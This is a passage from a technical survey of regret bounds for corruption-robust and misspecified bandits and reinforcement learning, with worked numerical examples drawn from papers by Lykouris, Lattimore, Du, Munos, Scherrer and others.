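In a Markov decision process, the adversary can also falsify transitions. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, divide the process into episodes of H steps. In some of them, the adversary chooses the rewards and transitions. Here C counts the corrupted episodes. With S states, A actions and T steps in all, their regret bound is of order

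(C + 1) · ( √(SAT) + SA(C + S) ),

multiplied by a power of H and logarithmic factors.

Without those factors, the bound for 20 states, 5 actions and a million steps is 12,000 with no corruption and 143,000 with ten corrupted episodes. If each episode has ten steps, those ten episodes contain at most 100 units of reward, so nearly all the increase comes from the method's difficulty in recovering from them.

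Elimination doesn't carry over directly from bandits. It chooses at random among the actions it hasn't eliminated, but a learner may need a long run of correct actions to reach a valuable state. If only one of two actions is right at each of 20 steps, random choice succeeds about once in a million episodes. Lykouris and colleagues prove that simple elimination can have regret that grows exponentially with H. Their algorithm combines optimistic planning with several layers of learners, in which the more robust layers correct the faster ones.

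Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2022), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm for which corruption now adds to the regret from ordinary exploration instead of multiplying it. For a finite number of states, its regret is of order √T + C, apart from factors for the size of the problem, and it doesn't need to know the total corruption C.

False transitions can do more harm than false rewards. A learner typically estimates an action's value as its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For the workshop machine that can jam, with setting B and γ = 0.9, the running state is worth about 7.6 and the jammed state about 4.9. A false reward between 0 and 1 changes a single estimate by at most 1, but mistaking "running" for "jammed" changes it by 0.9 × 2.7, about 2.4. Lykouris and colleagues note that other algorithms achieve near-optimal regret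 on arbitrary rewards if the transitions follow a fixed random rule, but they know of no comparable guarantee when an adversary chooses the transitions.

*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) allows random corruption of both the rewards and the next states that the learner sees. The data come from a fixed policy that tries every action, so the result concerns the accuracy of the learned values instead of regret. Standard Q-learning updates an estimate after every observation, so a single false value can distort it. The paper's algorithm collects a batch of observations for each state and action, limits the influence of extreme values, and updates all the estimates once per batch. One part of the error then shrinks as 1/√T, while another remains however much data the learner collects.

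When only the rewards are corrupt, the lasting error is of order √η, and Maity and Mitra show that this is the best possible dependence on η. The square root arises because the clean rewards may be heavy-tailed. Suppose 1% of rewards are false and the clean rewards have a standard deviation of about 1. A genuine reward of 10 that arrives once in 100 trials adds 0.1 to the average, but the learner can't tell it from a false one. Whether the learner counts or ignores such rewards, its estimate will be off by 0.1 either when they are false or when they are genuine. If genuine rewards lie within a known range, the learner can clip everything outside it, which reduces the lasting error in an estimated average to order η times the width of the range.

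## Treating approximation error as corrupted reward

A learner can suffer the effects of corruption even when every reward it receives is true. This happens when it has too many actions to try them all and uses a model to predict the rewards of the rest, because the model is usually a little wrong.

Suppose the workshop machine has 20 switches, each up or down, which allows about a million settings. The learner assumes that each switch raises or lowers the average quality score by a fixed amount, whatever the positions of the others. This makes the problem a linear bandit with 21 features, one for each switch and a constant for the base level. But the switches interact slightly, so the true scores don't quite fit the model.

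### From a wrong model to a corruption budget

Write f(a) for the true average reward of action a, and a·θ for the linear model's prediction, where θ is the list of feature weights. With the best choice of θ,

f(a) = a·θ + e(a),

where e(a) is the model's error. The misspecification ε is the largest size of e(a) over all actions. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* points out that learning in this world is equivalent to learning in a perfectly linear one where an adversary adds e(a) to the reward whenever the learner takes action a. No reward changes by more than ε, so C and C∞ are both at most εT.

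Unlike in the usual corruption setting, the learner here receives the true reward, and the "uncorrupted" linear reward exists only in the analysis. This matters little, because the regrets under the two rewards differ by at most 2εT.

The errors don't depend on the learner's random choices, so the rate for weak adversaries applies. Substituting εT for C∞ in that rate, d√T + √d·C∞, gives a worst-case regret of order

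d√T + ε√d · T.

Per trial, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second stays at ε√d. With 25 features and ε = 0.01, the permanent loss is of order 0.05 per trial.

### How predictions magnify errors

The limit of 2ε per trial in an ordinary bandit holds because the learner estimates each arm from that arm's own rewards. A learner that predicts the reward of an untested action combines the rewards of several other actions, and the errors in those rewards can add up.

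A smaller machine with three switches has eight settings and four features. The learner tests four settings, then tries to predict the score for "up, up, down".

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 | Weight in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | up | +½ |
| down | up | down | +½ |
| up | down | down | +½ |
| down | down | up | −½ |

If the scores are exactly linear, this weighted sum gives the right answer. Suppose instead that the three scores with positive weights are each ε above the linear model, and the other is ε below it. The prediction is then 2ε too high, where the factor of 2 is the square root of the number of features. The untested setting's true score may also be ε below the model, in which case the total error is 3ε.

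Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, show how to calculate this magnification for any set of features. For each choice of q actions to test, there is a largest value that a linear function can reach on another action while staying between −1 and 1 on the tested ones. Let λ be the smallest of these values across all choices. Then q tests cannot guarantee an error below ε(1 + λ) for every action, but they can guarantee an error of at most ε(1 + 2λ). For the machine with three switches and four tests, λ is 2, so no other method or choice of four settings could guarantee an error below 3ε.

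A good choice of tests keeps the magnification to order √d for any features. Lattimore and colleagues take the tests from a near-optimal version of the G-optimal design described in the previous section. Without noise, the learner needs to test only about 4d · ln ln d + 16 actions. It fits the model by weighted least squares and picks the action with the highest prediction, which is worse than the best action by at most

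2ε(1 + √(2d)).

For noisy rewards, they combine the design with elimination. The permanent loss is again of order ε√d per trial, with an extra factor of ln T if the learner doesn't know ε.

Standard algorithms can do much worse. Lattimore and colleagues give an example for LinUCB, the version of UCB for linear bandits. The available actions change from trial to trial, and each has two features, with true weights of ½ and −½. In the first half of the run, the learner has only one action on each trial, whose features alternate between (ε, 0) and (0, ε). The linear rewards are ε/2 and −ε/2, but errors of −ε and +ε reverse their signs, so the learner concludes that the weights are about −½ and ½. In the second half, it must choose between an action with features (2, 1), which is worth about ½, and one with features (0, 0), which is worth nothing. It expects the first action to give −½, so it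 takes the second. It can't learn about the weights from an action whose features are zero, so it never discovers its mistake. With an ε of 0.1 and a million trials, the learner loses about 250,000 in reward. A larger allowance for uncertainty fixes the algorithm, but the learner has to know ε to calculate that allowance.

### A lower bound of order ε√d

Lattimore and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor of √d in general. In their proof, they hide one good action among K and choose features that give no clue to which it is.

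1. One action has a reward of δ and all the others have 0, without noise. Each failed trial rules out only the action the learner tried, so finding the good one takes (K + 1)/2 trials on average.
2. Each action's features form a vector of length 1 with d components. At most d such vectors can be exactly perpendicular, but there is room for far more that are nearly so. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about fitting many points into few dimensions, K vectors can be arranged so that the inner product of any two lies between −τ and τ, where τ = √(8 ln K / (d − 1)).
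3. Let the weights θ be δ times the good action's feature vector. The linear model then predicts δ for the good action, because that vector's inner product with itself is 1. For every other action it predicts something between −δτ and δτ.
4. If these predictions were exactly right, each reward would show how closely the action's features align with those of the good action, and about d trials would be enough to find it. But the true rewards of the other actions are all 0, so the model's errors remove these hints. The errors are no larger than δτ, so this problem has a misspecification of at most ε = δτ.
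5. Each failed trial costs δ, which equals ε/τ.

The resulting bound is

regret(T) ≥ ε · √((d − 1)/(8 ln K)) · min(T, (K − 1)/2).

(The last factor slightly overstates the number of failures. When T is about K/2, the true figure is lower by about a quarter.)

For 1,000 features and a million actions, 8 ln K is about 110.5 and the square root is about 3.0, so with an ε of 0.1 the hidden action can have a reward of 0.30. After 10,000 trials, the learner has a 1% chance of having found it, and its expected loss is about 3,000.

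*Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* (Chan, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) restates the bound for several learners working at once. The bound depends only on the total number of trials, so splitting them among more machines doesn't reduce the loss per trial. They conclude that a loss of order ε√d per trial is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors, when there are far more actions than trials.

The table compares this lower bound with the guarantee for noiseless rewards, again for a million actions.

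| Features (d) | Unavoidable loss per trial | Guaranteed limit on the loss | Actions tested for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95ε | 30ε | 630 |
| 1,000 | 3.0ε | 91ε | 7,700 |
| 10,000 | 9.5ε | 285ε | 89,000 |

Both limits grow as √d, but the guarantee is about 30 times the lower bound. The true worst case could lie anywhere between them.

### Whether to add features

More features can reduce ε, but they also increase √d and the regret from learning the weights. In the regret rate, the misspecification term becomes larger than the learning term when T exceeds d/ε². With 25 features and an ε of 0.05, this happens after about 10,000 trials. Chan and colleagues suggest using a more flexible set of features when many trials are available, because the errors of a rigid model eventually outweigh the benefit of needing less exploration.

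They tested this on an artificial problem with 16,384 actions, each a string of 14 binary digits. A randomly initialised neural network generated the rewards. A linear model with 14 features explained 70% of the variation in rewards, and one with 210 features, which included pairs of digits, explained 87%. The learners with 14 features had clearly higher regret within a few hundred trials.

The worst-case formula does not predict this. Going from 14 to 210 features multiplies √d by 3.9, while the typical error falls by only about a third. If the largest error fell in the same proportion, ε√d would have more than doubled. The likely explanation is that a random network's errors, unlike those in the lower bound, aren't arranged to mislead the learner. Extra features don't always help, though. In an experiment on how strongly a protein binds to 65,536 short DNA sequences, Chan and colleagues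 got the best results with plain linear features.

### Is a good representation enough?

In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), Du, Kakade and colleagues introduced the idea of hiding one good action among nearly perpendicular vectors. They concluded that a good representation is not sufficient, and their paper started a dispute about what the result means.

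Their hard problem is a tree with H levels. The learner starts at the top and chooses between two branches at each level, and only one of the 2^(H−1) states at the bottom has a reward. The features can approximate the value of every action in every state, under any policy, to within ε. Even so, a learner that is to come within ½ of the best possible reward with 90% probability needs a number of runs of order

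min( number of states, 2^H, exp(dε²/16) ).

With 20 levels, 22,000 features and an ε of 0.1, all three quantities are close to a million. The learner can know the whole layout of the tree in advance, so the only difficulty is finding the reward.

Du and colleagues concluded that a good representation isn't enough unless its error is below a strict threshold, of order √(H/d). They expected the problem to arise in practice because almost any random choice of features makes the tree hard to learn, and because modern neural networks have many features, which lowers the threshold. They contrasted this with earlier work showing that if the features represent the optimal values exactly and nothing in the environment is random, the number of samples the learner needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

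Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, accept the theorem but question whether these representations are good. Someone who knows nothing about the rewards could have generated the features, so they can't help find the reward, and they fit it fairly well only because there are so many of them. Van Roy and Dong therefore judge the error ε relative to the number of features d. In a bandit with K actions, the hard examples require ε√d to be at least √(8 ln K), while learning is efficient if ε√d is small.

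For 1,000 features and a million actions, the hard examples require an ε of at least 0.33. If ε is below about 0.0003, Van Roy and Dong's method finds an action within ¼ of the best in about 28,000 trials. Neither condition covers the wide range of errors between these values, although Van Roy and Dong note that their method also works for part of it.

Lattimore and colleagues ask instead how much loss the designer will accept. To find an action less than δ worse than the best, a learner may need at least

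½ · exp( (d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)² )

tests. With 1,000 features, this is about 18 trillion for a loss of 2ε, 530,000 for 3ε and 74 for 5ε. Once the acceptable loss is of order ε√d, the number of tests needed is only slightly more than proportional to d. They conclude that good features are sufficient if and only if the designer can accept this magnified error.

In a later version of their paper, Du and colleagues credit both replies with showing that the lower bound's dependence on ε and d cannot be improved. The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics and differ over what counts as a good representation. The replies' standard is more useful because a designer can compare ε√d with the range of the rewards. With 1,000 features and an ε of 0.1, ε√d is about 3.2, so the guarantee is useless for rewards between 0 and 1, even though an error of 0.1 may look small.

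Both sides also point out that supervised learning doesn't have this problem. A model trained on n labelled examples has an average squared error of order d/n + ε², where d doesn't multiply ε. This average is over new cases from the same distribution as the examples. A learner that seeks reward instead chooses the action with the highest prediction, which may be highest because it is an overestimate.

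The positive results are more fragile in problems with several states. Lattimore and colleagues extend theirs to learners with a simulator, though the guarantee is weaker by an amount that depends on the effective horizon. They assume that the features approximate the action values of every policy. Du and colleagues left open whether representing only the optimal policy's values would be enough, even with no error. Windows on Theory's *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an account of a lecture by Kakade, reports that Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved an exponential lower bound for the linear case. Representing the optimal policy's choices instead of its values isn't enough either. Du and colleagues prove that a learner may need on the order of min(2^H, 2^d) runs even if a linear rule picks the right action in every state by a clear margin.

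### When only a few features matter

In the lower bound, the good action's weights can be spread over all d features. Dong and Yang (2023), in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, assume instead that only s of the features affect the reward, and that the learner doesn't know which.

Their algorithm lists every possible set of s features and, for each set, a grid of possible weights. It then looks for an action on which two of the remaining candidates clearly disagree, tries that action, and discards a candidate that the result contradicts. Each test removes at least one, so the number of tests is at most of order

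(1/ε)^s · (number of ways to choose s features from d).

The surviving candidate predicts every reward to within order ε, with no factor of √d. With 1,000 features and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives 10,000 tests if one feature matters and 50 million if two do. In the second case, a learner with only a million actions would do better to test them all.

Dong and Yang prove that the number of tests must grow exponentially in s if the learner has to keep its loss well below order sε. If a loss of order sε is acceptable, the number of tests is polynomial in s/ε. That loss is an improvement on ε√d when s is less than √d, which is about 32 for 1,000 features.

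### When the gaps are large

If the best action is far enough ahead of the others, magnified errors don't change which action looks best. The guarantee for noiseless bandits limits the loss to 2ε(1 + √(2d)), so if every other action is worse than the best by more than this, the learner must pick the best action and has no permanent loss. With 1,000 features and a smallest gap of 0.1, this requires an ε below about 0.0011. In the lower bound with the same number of features and a million actions, the gap is only 3ε.

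*Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems* (2020) proves a similar result for problems with several states in which nothing is random. The learner finds the optimal policy if the smallest gap between action values is at least

6√2 · ε · √(eluder dimension).

The eluder dimension measures how many actions a learner may have to try before their rewards determine the rewards of the remaining actions. For linear models with d parameters, it is d up to logarithmic factors. The number of runs the learner needs is then proportional to this dimension and doesn't grow exponentially with the number of steps.

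### When the model is most accurate for good actions

Designers often model good behaviour more carefully than bad behaviour. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* analyses this case by assuming that the model's error for each action is at most ρ times the action's gap Δₐ, which is how much worse the action is than the best one. With a ρ of 0.1, the model may be wrong by up to 0.05 for an action with a gap of 0.5, but it must be exact for the best action, whose gap is zero.

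The paper shows that any algorithm that tolerates corruption can then learn with no permanent loss. Here is a simplified version of the argument, where R is the true regret.

1. The model is exact for the best action and overestimates any other by at most ρΔₐ. An action with gap Δₐ therefore has a gap of at least (1 − ρ)Δₐ in the linear world. If ρ is at most ½, R is at most twice the regret in that world.
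2. Each error that counts towards C is at most ρ times the gap of the action taken. These gaps add up to R, so C is at most ρR.
3. Suppose the algorithm's regret in the linear world is at most A√T + B·C, where A and B depend on the problem. Then R ≤ 2A√T + 2BρR.
4. If ρ is at most 1/(4B), the last term is at most R/2. Subtracting it from both sides gives R ≤ 4A√T.

A learner that does well takes few bad actions, so it encounters few of the large errors. The full theorem has slightly larger constants and doesn't require the learner to know ρ.

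For linear bandits, B is about d, so this argument works for ρ up to about 1/d. A specialised algorithm in the same paper tolerates ρ up to about 1/√d. With 100 features, this raises the tolerable error from about 1% of an action's gap to about 10%, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper also adapts the hidden-action example to disprove an earlier conjecture that a fixed ρ would work for any number of features. In the adapted example, the model is exact for the good action and wrong by at most τδ for the others, whose gap is δ, so ρ equals τ. With 1,000 features and a million actions, an error of a third of the gap is enough to hide the best action.

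The reduction also applies to problems with several states, assuming that each policy's expected total error over an episode of H steps is at most ρ times its shortfall in value. If ρ is at most of order 1/(dH), up to logarithmic factors, regret grows only as √T. This assumption allows the true environment to be far from linear in states that only bad policies visit.

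## How small errors grow over a long horizon

In a bandit, a persistent reward error of at most ε reduces expected reward by at most 2ε per trial. In a problem with several states, the learner has to estimate total future reward, and it usually builds each estimate from other estimates, so errors can compound. Suppose the error is 0.01, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The effective horizon is then 100 steps, and no policy can have a value above 100.

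### Optimising a slightly wrong reward

Suppose every observed reward is within ε of the true one, the errors never change, and the learner finds the policy with the highest observed value. For any policy, the observed and true values differ by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ).

The learner may overrate its own policy by up to ε/(1−γ) and underrate the best policy by the same amount, so it loses at most 2ε/(1−γ). In the example, the loss is at most 2 out of 100.

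The loss can be that large if, for example, two settings of a machine earn 0.51 and 0.49 per step but both appear to earn 0.50. The learner may then pick the worse one and lose 0.02 on every step. By the two-world argument, every learner loses at least half as much, or 1 over 100 steps, either here or in a world with the two settings swapped. A longer horizon raises the total loss and the highest possible value in the same proportion, so a loss of 0.02 per step stays at 2% of the maximum.

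### Acting greedily on wrong values

The optimal value of an action in a given state is the expected total discounted reward from taking that action and then behaving optimally. A greedy learner picks the action with the highest estimated value. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) shows that if every estimate is within ε of the true value, the learner again loses at most 2ε/(1−γ).

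As in a bandit, the action that looks best is at most 2ε worse than the best one. If the learner acted optimally from the next step on, that would be the whole loss. But it may make a similar mistake at every later step, and the discounted losses can then add up to 2ε/(1−γ).

For example, suppose a machine has one state and two settings, which earn 0.50 and 0.48 per step. The action values are 50 and 49.98, because using the worse setting once reduces the total by only 0.02. If the learner estimates both at 49.99, it may choose the worse setting every time and lose 2 in total.

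This is the same figure as for a wrong reward, but achieving it requires much greater accuracy. Here ε is the error in a total that can reach 100, so an ε of 0.01 is one part in 10,000. With an error of 1% of the range, ε would be 1 and the bound would be 200, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 100. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a similar figure, a loss of up to 198% from a 1% error, and describes the bound as pessimistic but finite.

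The survey's figure comes from Singh and Yee's bound for a learner that estimates the values of states instead of actions. The learner uses the true rewards and transition probabilities to look one step ahead. If its value estimates are off by up to ε, it loses at most 2γε/(1−γ). If the rewards it uses are also wrong by up to α, the bound becomes (2γε + 2α)/(1−γ), which is 3.98 when γ = 0.99 and both errors are 0.01.

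Planning further ahead reduces the effect of errors in the value estimates. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) gives a bound for a learner that plans H steps ahead with a perfect model: it loses at most 2γᴴε/(1−γᴴ), where γ is the discount factor and ε is the value error. With γ = 0.99, planning ten steps ahead instead of one reduces the multiplier on ε from 198 to about 19. An imperfect model adds its own errors.

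Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss in value may not mean that a learner comes close to succeeding at its task. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for reaching a goal 500 steps away is worth about 0.007 at the start. A learner whose value estimates are off by 0.01 might never reach the goal, even though its loss would look negligible.

### Making a new error in every round

Value iteration is a standard way to compute state values. In each round, the learner applies the Bellman update, which replaces every state's value with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next-state value. An exact update shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. Approximate value iteration adds a new error of up to ε each round, for instance because the learner fits a simple model to the updated values.

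Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, gives a short proof of the resulting bound:

1. If the largest error before a round is e, it is at most γe + ε afterwards. Over many rounds, the limit on the error approaches ε/(1−γ).
2. A policy that is greedy for these values loses at most 2γ/(1−γ) times their error.

Multiplying the two factors gives a loss of at most

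2γε/(1−γ)²

in the limit. The same bound holds for approximate policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and switching to the greedy policy for those estimates. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári (2010), in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, quote this version from a 1996 textbook by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis.

In the example, the values can be off by 1, and the greedy step multiplies this error by 198. The table shows how the bounds grow with the horizon when ε is 0.01.

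| γ | Highest possible value | Wrong reward, or greedy choice on wrong action values | New error in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 198 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 20 | 19,980 |

A bound of 198 is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 at γ = 0.99, the learner would have to keep the error in each round below about 0.00005.

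### A chain of states that reaches the bound

*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) proves that this bound can't be tightened, even though it looks loose. The proof uses a chain of states that Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis devised for policy iteration, and shows that approximate value iteration can also do as badly on it as the bound allows.

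In a version with rewards between 0 and 1, seventy states lie in a row. In state 1 the learner can only stay, for a reward of 1 per step. In any other state it can move down one state for a reward of 1, or stay for a smaller reward, which falls from 0.98 in state 2 to 0.01 in state 70. Moving is always best, so every state has a true value of 100.

The learner starts with the correct values. In round k, it makes an error of −0.01 in state k and +0.01 in state k + 1, and no new errors elsewhere. Since each state's value depends on the state below it, the underestimate and the overestimate both move up the chain by one state per round, growing each round.

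| Rounds | Underestimated state | Overestimated state | Reward for staying in the overestimated state | Loss from staying there forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State 1: 99.99 | State 2: 100.01 | 0.98 | 2 |
| 10 | State 10: 99.90 | State 11: 100.10 | 0.81 | 19 |
| 30 | State 30: 99.74 | State 31: 100.26 | 0.48 | 52 |
| 69 | State 69: 99.50 | State 70: 100.50 | 0.01 | 99 |

After 69 rounds, a learner in state 70 compares two options. Moving gives 1 now and leads to a state that seems worth 99.50, while staying gives 0.01 now and leads to one that seems worth 100.50. After discounting, the options tie at about 99.5. The learner can therefore stay, and if it stays forever, it earns about 1 instead of 100. If rewards could have any size, longer chains would bring the loss arbitrarily close to 198.

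These errors could come from a faulty reward signal that is slightly too low in one state and slightly too high in the next, with this pair of errors moving up the chain each round. A constant error of the same size would cause a loss of at most 2, because the learner would correctly solve a single, slightly wrong problem. The shifting error causes a loss of 99 even though it nearly averages out, since each state from 2 to 69 has one reading that is too high and one that is too low. A learner that averaged its rewards over all rounds before computing any values would lose almost nothing.

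### Policies that change over time

In this chain, a learner can avoid staying stuck by alternating between the policies from the last two rounds, which reduces its loss from 99 to 0.99. The last policy gets stuck only in state 70, and the one before it gets stuck only in state 69. The learner therefore stays in state 70 for one step, then moves down the chain without stopping again.

Scherrer and Lesner generalise this by having the learner keep its last m policies and cycle through them, newest first. In the limit of many rounds, the loss is at most

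2γε / ((1−γ)(1−γᵐ)).

In the example, this limit is 198 for a single policy, 21 for ten policies and 3.1 for a hundred. If the learner cycles through every policy since the start, the limit approaches 2γε/(1−γ), or 1.98.

This works because each round builds on the values from the round before, so the final estimate is roughly the value of following the newest policy for one step, the previous policy for the next step, and so on back to the start. That can be far from the value of repeating the newest policy forever. In state 70, the estimate is 100.5, following that sequence of policies earns about 99, and repeating the newest policy earns about 1.

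Value iteration needs no other change, although the learner has to store the old policies. In policy iteration, the learner must also estimate the value of the whole cycle in each round, instead of the value of the newest policy.

Munos points out that if the values converge during value iteration, a single policy's loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ), which is 2 in the example. Convergence sometimes happens in practice but is not guaranteed, and in the chain the shifting errors prevent it.

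### Limits that hold for every algorithm

The chain limits the usual forms of value iteration and policy iteration, but a learner can avoid this limit by using a different algorithm. A limit on every algorithm must come from something no algorithm can change, such as the class of functions used to represent values.

Errors can grow even when the class of value functions contains the optimal values. In one example with two states and no rewards, state 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. The learner represents their values as w and 2w, which is exactly right when w = 0. For any other w, the Bellman update assigns both states the value 2γw. The least-squares fit then multiplies w by 6γ/5, which is 1.188 when γ is 0.99. An initial w of 0.01 grows to about 55 after 50 rounds.

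Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, discuss well-known examples of this kind and measure a class by its inherent Bellman error. For a class F of value functions, this is the worst result of applying one exact Bellman update T to a member of the class and then finding the closest member:

inherent Bellman error = max over f in F of [ min over g in F of (largest gap between g and Tf) ].

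It is zero if the update never leads out of the class. In the two-state example it is infinite, because the gap grows with w.

Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, use this measure to prove a limit on every algorithm. In their setting, the learner goes through K episodes of H steps, with d features at each step, and values are scaled so that none exceeds 1. If the inherent Bellman error is I, any algorithm has a regret on some problem of at least order

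Hd√K + H√d · I · K.

The second term is a permanent loss of order H√d · I per episode, so the error at each step is multiplied by √d, as in a misspecified linear bandit. With ten steps, 25 features and an I of 0.001, the formula gives 0.05 per episode. Zanette and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves a loss of this order, but they don't know how to run it efficiently.

For a given I, the loss grows in proportion to H, not H². The learner has a separate value function and policy for each step of the episode, so its policy changes over time, as in Scherrer and Lesner's remedy.

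More recent bounds contain similar terms. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) studies problems in which the learner's actions don't affect the random part of the state. The inherent Bellman error again adds regret in proportion to the number of episodes. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves a bound for learners penalized for deviating from a reference policy. It is an open question whether that bound's dependence on the horizon can be improved.

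### A higher price when the data are fixed

A learner that can't collect new data may lose much more. In *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Golowich and Moitra (2024) measure the learner's loss against a reference policy whose typical behaviour is well represented in a fixed dataset. They prove that every algorithm has a loss of at least order √I on some problem, where I is the inherent Bellman error, even with two features, two steps and four actions. Reducing the loss by a factor of 10 therefore requires reducing I by a factor of 100. The paper also gives an algorithm that achieves this dependence on I.

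The proof starts with a problem in which the second step's reward is a weighted sum of two features. The data show that the second weight is 1, but the first could be 1 or −1. The two available actions have first features of 1 and −1, and both have a second feature of almost 1. The reference policy chooses each action with equal probability, so the first feature averages to zero and the expected reward is about 1 whichever value the first weight has.

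A learner that relies on what it knows picks the action with the slightly larger second feature. A model error of size I is enough to change which action that is, which switches the first feature between 1 and −1. If the unknown weight and the first feature have opposite signs, the learner earns almost nothing.

The learner could solve this case by tossing a coin. To stop that from working in general, Golowich and Moitra add a series of states in which the difference between the second features grows in small steps, from about I to about √I. Where the difference is about √I, tossing a coin loses reward of order √I. But neighbouring states are so alike that the learner can't safely behave very differently in them. It therefore can't toss a coin at one end of the series and commit to one action at the other, so it loses reward of order √I in some state.

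A learner that could try the actions would soon discover the missing weight, which is why the loss is proportional to I, rather than to its square root, when new data are available. The reference policy in this proof isn't optimal, and Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the square root is still necessary with an optimal one.

### Average error instead of the largest error

All the bounds so far use the largest error in any state. Farahmand and colleagues call this pessimistic, because a learned function can have a small average error and still be badly wrong in a few states. Most learning methods minimise an average, such as the mean squared error, so they do not control the largest error.

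Munos proves bounds that use the average instead. Let μ be the distribution of states in the training data, and let C be the largest ratio between the probability of reaching a state in one step, from any state and with any action, and its probability under μ. For value iteration,

loss ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² · C · (mean error under μ).

A similar bound uses √C and the root mean square error. Its horizon factor is the same, so the improvement comes entirely from measuring the error differently.

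Munos illustrates the difference with a product that wears out, such as a car. At each step the owner keeps it or pays 50 to replace it, and a breakdown costs 70. Running costs jump at certain levels of wear. The learner approximates the values with a sum of smooth cosine curves. With γ = 0.6, the factor 2γ/(1−γ)² is 7.5. The guaranteed limits on the loss in the table are the measured errors multiplied by this factor.

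| Data and model | Limit from the largest error | Limit from the mean error | Limit from the root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points, 20 curves | 93 | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| 2,000 points, 40 curves | 93 | 0.4 | 6.7 |

More data and more curves don't reduce the largest error, because a smooth function can't reproduce a jump. They do reduce the average errors, and therefore the bounds based on those averages.

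This approach depends on C being small. In the car example C is about 6, because wear increases by a random amount and no single level is very likely. If some action always leads to a particular state and the training data cover N states equally, C is N. With 1,000 states, a mean error of 0.001 could come from an error of 1 in a single state, and multiplying the mean by C gives that worst-case error of 1.

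Munos also proves a version that allows some deterministic transitions. It replaces C with a discounted average of how much any sequence of policies can concentrate the learner in particular states. If every action permutes the states, a learner that starts evenly spread over them stays that way, and this coefficient is 1, whereas C is N. But if some policy can bring the learner to one state from everywhere, the coefficient is also N. The house robot that goes to the shower and stays there is close to this case. A small average error is therefore reassuring only if the learner can't concentrate in the states where the errors are large.

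Other work weakens these requirements:

- Farahmand and colleagues replace the largest ratio between the two distributions with its root mean square. For a policy that gathers the learner in one of 1,000 states, this reduces the multiplier on the root mean square error from about 32 to about 6, apart from constants.
- *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) shows that conservative policy iteration, which changes its policy gradually, needs data that match only the states the optimal policy visits. An expert may know roughly which states those are.

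How well a dataset covers the states a policy visits matters even more when the learner can't add to it.

Later errors also matter more. In Munos's analysis, an error made j rounds before the end has a weight of about γʲ. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) still builds on this result. At γ = 0.99, an error made 100 rounds before the last counts for 37% as much as one made in the last round, and an error made 500 rounds before counts for less than 1%. Farahmand and colleagues therefore advise using more data or a better model in the later rounds.

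More data can't remove all of the loss if the class of functions is fixed. Munos and Szepesvári prove an upper bound on the loss that, as the number of samples grows, approaches the product of the horizon factor, a concentration factor, and the average-error version of the inherent Bellman error. To bring this product to zero, the designer has to use a richer class as the data grow. Munos and Szepesvári prove that this works when the rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly from state to state.

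### Avoiding a factor of the horizon

Recent papers have reduced the horizon factor for some parts of the error. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) bounds the difference between a policy's estimated and true value. Earlier bounds of this type limited the error in a single Bellman update and then converted it into an error in value, which gave a factor of 1/(1−γ)². The paper works directly with discounted total rewards and gets a factor of 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, this reduces the factor from 10,000 to 100. The bound also requires an estimate of how quickly the influence of the starting state fades.

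*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) estimates how often a policy visits each state and action, relative to the data, instead of building values round by round. Its error from an imperfect model grows as √(δ/(1−γ)), where δ measures the model's error as a kind of divergence. The standard method's corresponding error has a factor of 1/(1−γ), though it measures the model's error differently. The new method's error from limited data still grows as 1/(1−γ).

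Both results concern the accuracy of a policy's estimated value. A learner that uses such estimates in ordinary policy iteration can still end up with a policy whose value falls short of the optimum by 2γ/(1−γ)² times the largest estimation error.

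## Learning from a fixed dataset or a learned reward model

A learner that can retry an action will eventually discover whether it overrated that action. Many learners can't check their estimates this way. A hospital may let a program learn only from records of past treatments. A company that trains a language model usually collects human ratings once, fits a reward model to them, and then optimises the reward model's scores. In such cases, the loss depends on the size of the errors and on how well the data cover the learner's final policy.

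### The coverage coefficient

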